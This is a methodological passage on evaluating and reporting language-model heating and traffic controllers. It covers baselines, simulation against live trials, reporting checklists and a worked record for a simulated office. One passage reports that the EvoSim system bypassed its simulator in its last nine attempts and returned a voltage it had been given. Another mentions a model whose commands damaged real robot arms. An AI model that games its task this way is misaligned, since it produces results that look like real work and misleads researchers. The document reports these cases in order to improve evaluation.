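In Alsaqabi's simulated junction, the size of the improvement depended on the baseline. The learned controller reduced delay by 46% compared with fixed-time signals, but by only 34% compared with actuated signals, which use detectors to extend a green light while cars are arriving. If the delay under fixed-time signals is 100, it is 54 with the learned controller and about 82 with actuated signals. Actuated signals, which many cities already use, would therefore provide roughly 18 points of the 46-point reduction.

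The office's 20% could shrink even more. Suppose the language-model controller uses 80 kWh of heating energy a day, and the team compares it with three baselines that keep the staff equally comfortable:

| Baseline | Baseline's energy per day | Saving from the language-model controller |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 21 °C, day and night | 100 kWh | 20% |
| Fixed timetable | 91 kWh | 12% |
| Tuned rule that starts heating earlier on colder mornings | 83 kWh | 4% |

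All three percentages are correct, but only 3 of the 20 kWh saved against the constant setpoint could be due to the language model's judgement. The other 17 kWh come from not heating an empty building and from starting the heating at the right time, and a few lines of ordinary code can do both.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), cites savings of 30–50% from thermostats that respond to occupancy and adjust their target to the outdoor climate. That range won't apply to every office, but because conventional controls can save this much, a 20% gain over a constant setpoint is not evidence that a building needs a language model.

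Fields other than buildings have the same problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 76 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Weak baselines made the results look too good, and because researchers tended not to report negative results, the field as a whole looked even better.

### When live tests are slow, costly or dangerous

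Many researchers would object that a live test is too much to ask, and the time it takes is a serious obstacle. Mulayim and colleagues tested two controllers, neither of which used a language model, for one month each in an occupied house. Compared with a constant setpoint, the predictive controller saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%), and the reinforcement-learning controller saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%). These two months of testing were not enough to show which controller was better. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four months per controller, which is longer than many winters last.

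Simulation is much faster than a live trial. The model calls in *ThermoLLM* took about four seconds each, and at that speed a simulation of the office could cover 30 days in a little over three hours.

Live results can also be wrong. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, discuss a review of 80 field studies in commercial buildings. In 46 of them the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from the rooms next door. If a new controller lets one room cool, the neighbouring rooms lose heat to it and their heating has to work harder. With steady prices, the size of the error depends on how easily heat passes through the walls:

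overstatement / true saving = heat flow per degree to the neighbouring rooms / heat flow per degree to the outdoors

In Khabbazi and Kircher's example, the first flow is 90 watts per degree and the second is 45, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. Over five cold days, the cost of heating the controlled zone fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the true saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the whole bill. If the room had no outside walls, none of the apparent saving would be real. This example is itself a simulation, and it shows an error that dozens of live studies had not corrected.

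Researchers can therefore use simulation on its own to find failures, reject poor designs and choose which candidates to test live. If the office's controller lets the simulated pipes freeze whenever a call fails at midnight, its developers can fix the fallback without first repeating the failure in a real building.

However, a simulated failure may be an artefact of the simulator. If the controller misses the 08:00 target on most simulated mornings, the team can run the existing timetable on the same mornings. If the timetable also fails in the simulator but is known to work in the real office, the simulated radiators are probably too weak. Sargent also describes testing the simulator under extreme conditions, where the correct result is easy to predict. For example, with the heating off and nobody inside, the simulated room should slowly approach the outdoor temperature. A team that skips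 such checks may reject a good controller.

Release based on simulation alone is much harder to justify, although there are precedents. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, simulated trials already replace some human trials, especially those that assess the risk of drug interactions. NASA relies on models more than most industries do, because many of its systems are one of a kind and it can do only limited testing in real operation.

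These precedents offer weaker support for a language-model-driven controller than they may seem to. FDA's guidance, for example, covers models based on physical or biological principles, whose equations engineers can compare with measurements. No such equations exist for a hosted model's next setpoint. Some failures also come from things the simulator doesn't represent. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial building where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control methods. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's leading score on simulated RoboDojo tasks did not predict the commands that damaged real robot arms.

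Wrongly releasing a controller is also a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one, because it may hurt somebody, while a wrong rejection only loses one candidate. For the office, good simulated results would justify a supervised trial with firm temperature limits, but not a winter of unattended use. At the junction, the city could first run the controller on live sensor data while the existing system keeps control of the lights. This would reveal late answers and lost calls without endangering anyone, but it would not show how drivers would respond to the controller's decisions.

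### One sentence at five strengths

The original sentence is also too broad, because it refers to "office energy use" when the simulation covers only heating. If heating accounts for half of the office's energy use, a 20% cut in heating energy is a 10% cut overall. The versions below correct this and use invented figures.

| Claim | Sentence the evidence would support |
|---|---|
| This recorded run occurred | "In one recorded simulation of 30 winter days, our controller used 20% less heating energy than a constant setpoint of 21 °C." |
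| This snapshot performs at this level in this simulator | "With the 15 September 2026 snapshot, our controller used an average of 80 kWh of heating energy a day in our office simulator (95% interval 76–84), over 30 winter days with two runs of each." |
| This method beats a baseline there | "On the same simulated days and with equal comfort, our controller used 4% less heating energy than a tuned weather-based rule (95% interval 1–6%)." |
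| The advantage holds across models and simulators | "With four language models and three independently built simulators, our controller used less heating energy than the tuned rule in 11 of 12 combinations, with a median saving of 3%." |
| The result will hold in a stated deployment | "Based on these simulations and a matched live trial in this office, we expect the same snapshot to use 1–5% less heating energy here than the tuned rule from January to March 2027." |

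## What should the study report?

Readers can check a claim at any of these five strengths only if the study has recorded the right details. Several groups have published checklists for research that uses language models, but these concentrate on the model. A controller study must also describe its simulator, its timing and what happened when calls failed.

### What existing checklists require

Dong and colleagues, whose audit found an exact snapshot in only 14% of mentions of closed models, propose a checklist that researchers complete once for each model they use. Six items apply to every model: its exact name and version, its role in the study, the date of access, the full prompts, the sampling settings, and the number of runs with their variation. For a hosted model there are four more:

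- the access route, meaning the provider, endpoint, region and interface version, and whether the model had memory, web search or other tools;
- the deprecation status, with any announced retirement date and the day on which the researchers looked it up;
- a plan for replication after retirement, which can be released raw outputs, a named open-weight substitute with its own result, or a statement that exact replication will be impossible;
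- usage and cost, such as the number of calls and tokens and the approximate spending.

Dong and colleagues compared these items with earlier checklists, including GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026 for behavioural science, and the checklist that authors complete when submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

| Item | GUIDE-LLM | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
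| Exact name and version | Yes | Partly |
| Date of access | Yes | No |
| Full prompts | Yes | Partly |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Partly |
| Number of runs and variation | Partly | Yes |
| Access route | Yes | Partly |
| Deprecation status | No | No |
| Plan for after retirement | No | No |
| Usage and cost | Optional | Partly |

GUIDE-LLM is better than the NeurIPS checklist for identifying a hosted model, but weaker on variation between runs. Neither covers what happens after the provider retires the model. The comparison starts from Dong and colleagues' items, so it can't show what else GUIDE-LLM and the NeurIPS checklist require.

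*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its eight guidelines, written by 22 researchers, cover the model's version and configuration, the design of the surrounding system, baselines and human checks of the outputs, among other things. They separate what a study must do, which is mostly to disclose details such as the prompts, from what it should do, which mostly concerns method. Researchers may depart from a "should" item if they briefly explain why.

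### What a controller study has to add

Dong and colleagues' ten items for a hosted model don't cover everything that can affect the office controller's results. Two teams could give the same answers to all ten and get different results because, for example, only one of them restarts simulated days on which a call fails.

The checklist has no item for the simulator's version, whether the simulated clock stops while the model answers, or the fallback when no answer arrives. Under the checklist, releasing the model's outputs counts as a plan for after the model is retired, but no item covers how many of the study's own decisions came from stored answers or what the software did when the cache had no matching answer.

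Baltes and colleagues come closer, with a guideline that covers session traces, which are logs of the exchanges with the model and of the software as it ran. A complete trace of a controller would include failed calls and fallbacks. But their subject is software engineering, and none of their eight guidelines is specifically about simulators. Baltes and colleagues also describe the NeurIPS checklist as covering the experimental setup, among other things. Authors could report the simulator's version there, but they are unlikely to think of including the timing rules under such a general heading.

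### How much researchers report now

In December 2025, Siddiq and colleagues measured reporting in 640 software engineering papers, 394 from an earlier literature review and 246 from three leading conferences. Two researchers experienced in evaluating published code checked each paper and its files for seven kinds of problem.

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Access or licence restrictions, or unclear terms | 35.9% |
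| Missing, incomplete or unusable code | 35.5% |
| Missing versions of models, data or software | 32.2% |
| Incomplete description of the computing environment | 21.1% |
| Missing model files, prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Missing or poorly described data | 8.0% |
| Poor instructions | 3.6% |
| None of these | 13.3% |

The 9.2% is probably too low. It corresponds to 59 papers, but Siddiq and colleagues report that 199 papers did not specify their exact prompt templates and 88 did not document their sampling settings. Some of the 199 may have included their prompts in their code or used models that need none, but the counts of 59 and 199 are still hard to reconcile. Prompts are too important to leave out. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

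The share of papers with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. In the same six-year sample, missing versions rose from none of the seven papers in 2020 to 12.5% in 2022 and 40.8% in 2025. The sample also changed, with most of the later papers coming from the three leading conferences, which evaluate authors' code. That could explain some of the improvement in code, but it is less likely to explain the rise in missing versions, since stricter conferences should have lowered that figure. The growing use of hosted models is a more plausible cause.

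Conferences award badges to papers after reviewers check their code and data, but readers can infer little from a badge about whether a paper identifies its model and software versions. In 2025, 17 of the 34 papers with a badge (50%) had version problems, compared with 52 of the 135 without one (39%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that badged papers do better.

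Authors also tend not to discuss the weaknesses of their own studies. Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Evertz and colleagues, which covered 72 security and software-engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one problem specific to language models, and their authors discussed only 15.7% of the problems found.

### A detailed record with gaps

*EvoSim* (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough record. EvoSim builds computer models of batteries, so it isn't a controller, but it has similar parts. A language model makes a series of choices, and COMSOL, a commercial physics simulator, calculates the result of each.

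Each run has its own record, which contains the task, hashes of the input files, the code revision, the simulation budget, the submitted battery model, the numerical results and the final decision. Rejected models stay in the record, with their logs and the reason for rejection. A submission that crashes still uses up one attempt, so the team can't discard failures. Anyone with the saved files can solve a chosen battery model again without calling the language model.

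The record also changes how one of the main results should be read. Of the three versions of the system compared, the one without earlier notes had a voltage error of 89.5 millivolts, which the summary table lists as unchanged through 12 attempts. According to the log in the appendix, the system bypassed the simulator in the last nine attempts and returned a voltage it had been given. It tried to build a working model only in the first three, so the other nine are weak evidence that more attempts wouldn't have helped.

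Song and colleagues report much less about the language model. They name it only as "gpt-5.5", without a snapshot date, and don't give the run dates, provider or route. They say that temperature and another sampling setting were the same in every condition but don't give the values. They summarise the prompts instead of printing them, and don't list the model's raw replies among the saved files. They also give no version number for COMSOL. Another team could check the battery calculations but could not replay the decisions that led to them. The three-way comparison had only one run per condition, so it can't show how much the results would vary.

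### A completed record for the office

The record below uses invented details. It covers the 30 simulated winter days, each run twice, and a live trial on ten working days. At 96 decisions a day, that makes 5,760 simulated decisions and 960 live ones.

| Item | The office's record | Question a reader can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | `model-x-2026-09-15`; every reply carried the same version string | Which model produced the results? |
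| Provider and route | Direct from the provider, European endpoint; no memory, search or tools | Could a reseller have substituted another model? |
| Dates | Simulation 5–16 October 2026; live trial 16–27 November 2026 | Did the provider announce any changes during the study? |
| Retirement | Still served on 1 December 2026; retirement no earlier than 15 September 2027 | How long can others repeat the calls? |
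| Settings | Temperature 1.0, low reasoning effort, at most 600 output tokens, all set explicitly | Could a change in the provider's defaults have affected the results? |
| Prompts | Template 7 in full, and all 6,720 completed prompts | What information did the model have at each decision? |
| Parser | Version 1.4; reads only the "setpoint" field and rejects values outside 16–23 °C | Did the thermostat get the number in the model's answer? |
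| Simulator | Version 2.3.1, with file hash; one-minute steps; windows always closed | What building does the result describe, and what is missing from it? |
| Weather and seeds | 30 named days from three winters; seeds 1–30 for staff movements; no seed available for the model | Can others recreate the same days? |
| Repeats | Two runs of each day, at least 24 hours apart | How much of the variation comes from the model? |
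| Cache | Key contains prompt, snapshot, settings and run number; new call after a miss; 288 hits in 5,760 lookups (5%) | How many decisions reused an earlier answer? |
| Failures | No usable answer after one retry in 22 simulated and 6 live decisions; no day restarted | Did the team leave out bad days? |
| Fallback | Keep the old setpoint for two decisions, then follow the fixed timetable | What controlled the heating when the model didn't? |
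| Delay | Median 2 seconds, longest 41; clock stopped in simulation only | Would the controller still work at real speed? |
| Usage and cost | 6,404 model answers, about $141 | Can another group afford to repeat it? |

The cache hits came from quiet nights, when the same weekday, time and readings occurred more than once in a run. Four of the six live failures came from a single outage, between 07:10 and 08:10 on 19 November, and the staff arrived to a cold office that morning. The 0.6% failure rate doesn't show this, so the record should also give the time of each failure.

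The team should report where the decisions came from for each result separately. An overall share would mix simulated and real decisions, and might make the simulated energy figure seem partly based on live operation.

| Result | Stored answers | Live calls in simulation | Live calls in real operation | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kWh a day in the simulator | 5.0% | 94.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Replay of the same runs | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
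| Energy used in the live trial | 0% | 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

With this record, other researchers can find out why their result differs. Suppose a second team repeats the simulation in spring 2027 and gets 88 kWh a day instead of 80. It should first replay the stored answers. If the replay gives 80, the parser, simulator and energy calculation match the originals, so the difference must come from the new model answers. The team can then look for a change at the provider or run more repeats. If the replay gives 88, or stops at a prompt that isn't in the cache, the software differs. The first prompt that fails to match shows when the two simulations diverged, and the version numbers and hashes show which files to compare.

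### The burden on small groups

A record with 15 items may look like too much work for a small team, and Dong and colleagues warn that checklists must not become so demanding that they hurt researchers with few resources. They want reviewers to treat the items as things to report, not as grounds for rejection. They also think a reviewer who requests a larger or paid model should have to show that the claim can't be judged without it. Baltes and colleagues apply a standard of "reasonable efforts", under which reviewers should not accept a paper whose authors made no such effort, but also should not reject one for missing an impossible goal.

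Some researchers would require less. According to Baltes and colleagues, guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human–computer interaction take authors' time and page limits into account, and require a prompt to be reported only if it is central to the paper's claims. That is sensible for a study that used a model to sort a few survey answers, but it would exempt few prompts in a controller study, where the prompt affects every action.

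Software can collect most of the office's record automatically. At about 630 tokens per call, all the prompts and answers would take up roughly 16 megabytes. A team that can't do everything should start with the raw answers, version strings, dates and failures, because it can't recover these later, when the model may have been retired. It can still work out the cost or tidy the instructions a year later.

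An open-weight comparison adds work, but it need not take much computing time. Siddiq and colleagues recommend at least one for every study of a closed model, and Baltes and colleagues include it among their eight guidelines. If a small model on the office's own computer took five seconds per decision, it would finish all 5,760 simulated decisions in eight hours. Suppose energy use was 83 kWh a day with the small model, 80 with the hosted model and 83 with the tuned weather-based rule. Other groups could reproduce the small model's result indefinitely. The comparison would also show that the reported advantage over the tuned rule depends on the hosted model, which its provider may withdraw.

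### Outputs that a team can't release

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold part of the record. The live prompts contain the staff's working hours and the room's temperature every 15 minutes, which a burglar could use to work out when the building is empty. Comfort ratings, as in the Yokohama office, would add personal data to the prompts. A provider's terms or a commercial simulator's licence may also restrict publication.

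The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues make exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality, and those by Dong and colleagues allow a stated reason in place of the prompts. A study should use these exceptions only for the sensitive material. The office could publish all the simulated prompts and answers, since no real person appears in them, and withhold the live ones. For the live trial, it could publish daily energy totals, failure counts and a hash of the complete log. An independent researcher could later inspect the log at the office and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since publication.

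If the provider's terms prevent the team from releasing all the answers, Siddiq and colleagues suggest publishing examples of requests and responses, along with the model identifier, interface version and access date. A few examples would help others rebuild the prompt and parser but wouldn't be enough for a replay, so the team's paper should not describe its result as replayable by others.

### Identifiers that providers don't disclose

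Most of the models that Ren and colleagues probed returned no version string. When a provider doesn't disclose the version, researchers should write "not disclosed by the provider, checked on 5 October 2026". If they left the entry blank, readers couldn't tell whether the provider had withheld the version or the researchers had forgotten to report it.

The team can also send the borderline heating prompt 100 times before the study and 100 times after it, and report the results as indirect evidence. At the rate in the office's record, this check would cost about $4.40.

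Some results will still be impossible to repeat exactly, and the paper should say so. Dong and colleagues give a worked example of an imaginary study that used `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`. Its record, dated August 2026, gives the model's scheduled shutdown as 23 October and states that nobody will be able to repeat the calls through an official interface after that. The office could write:

> "We used a hosted snapshot that the provider may retire after 15 September 2027. Once it does, outside researchers cannot repeat our live calls. They can still replay the simulated runs from the stored answers and run the open-weight comparison from the beginning."
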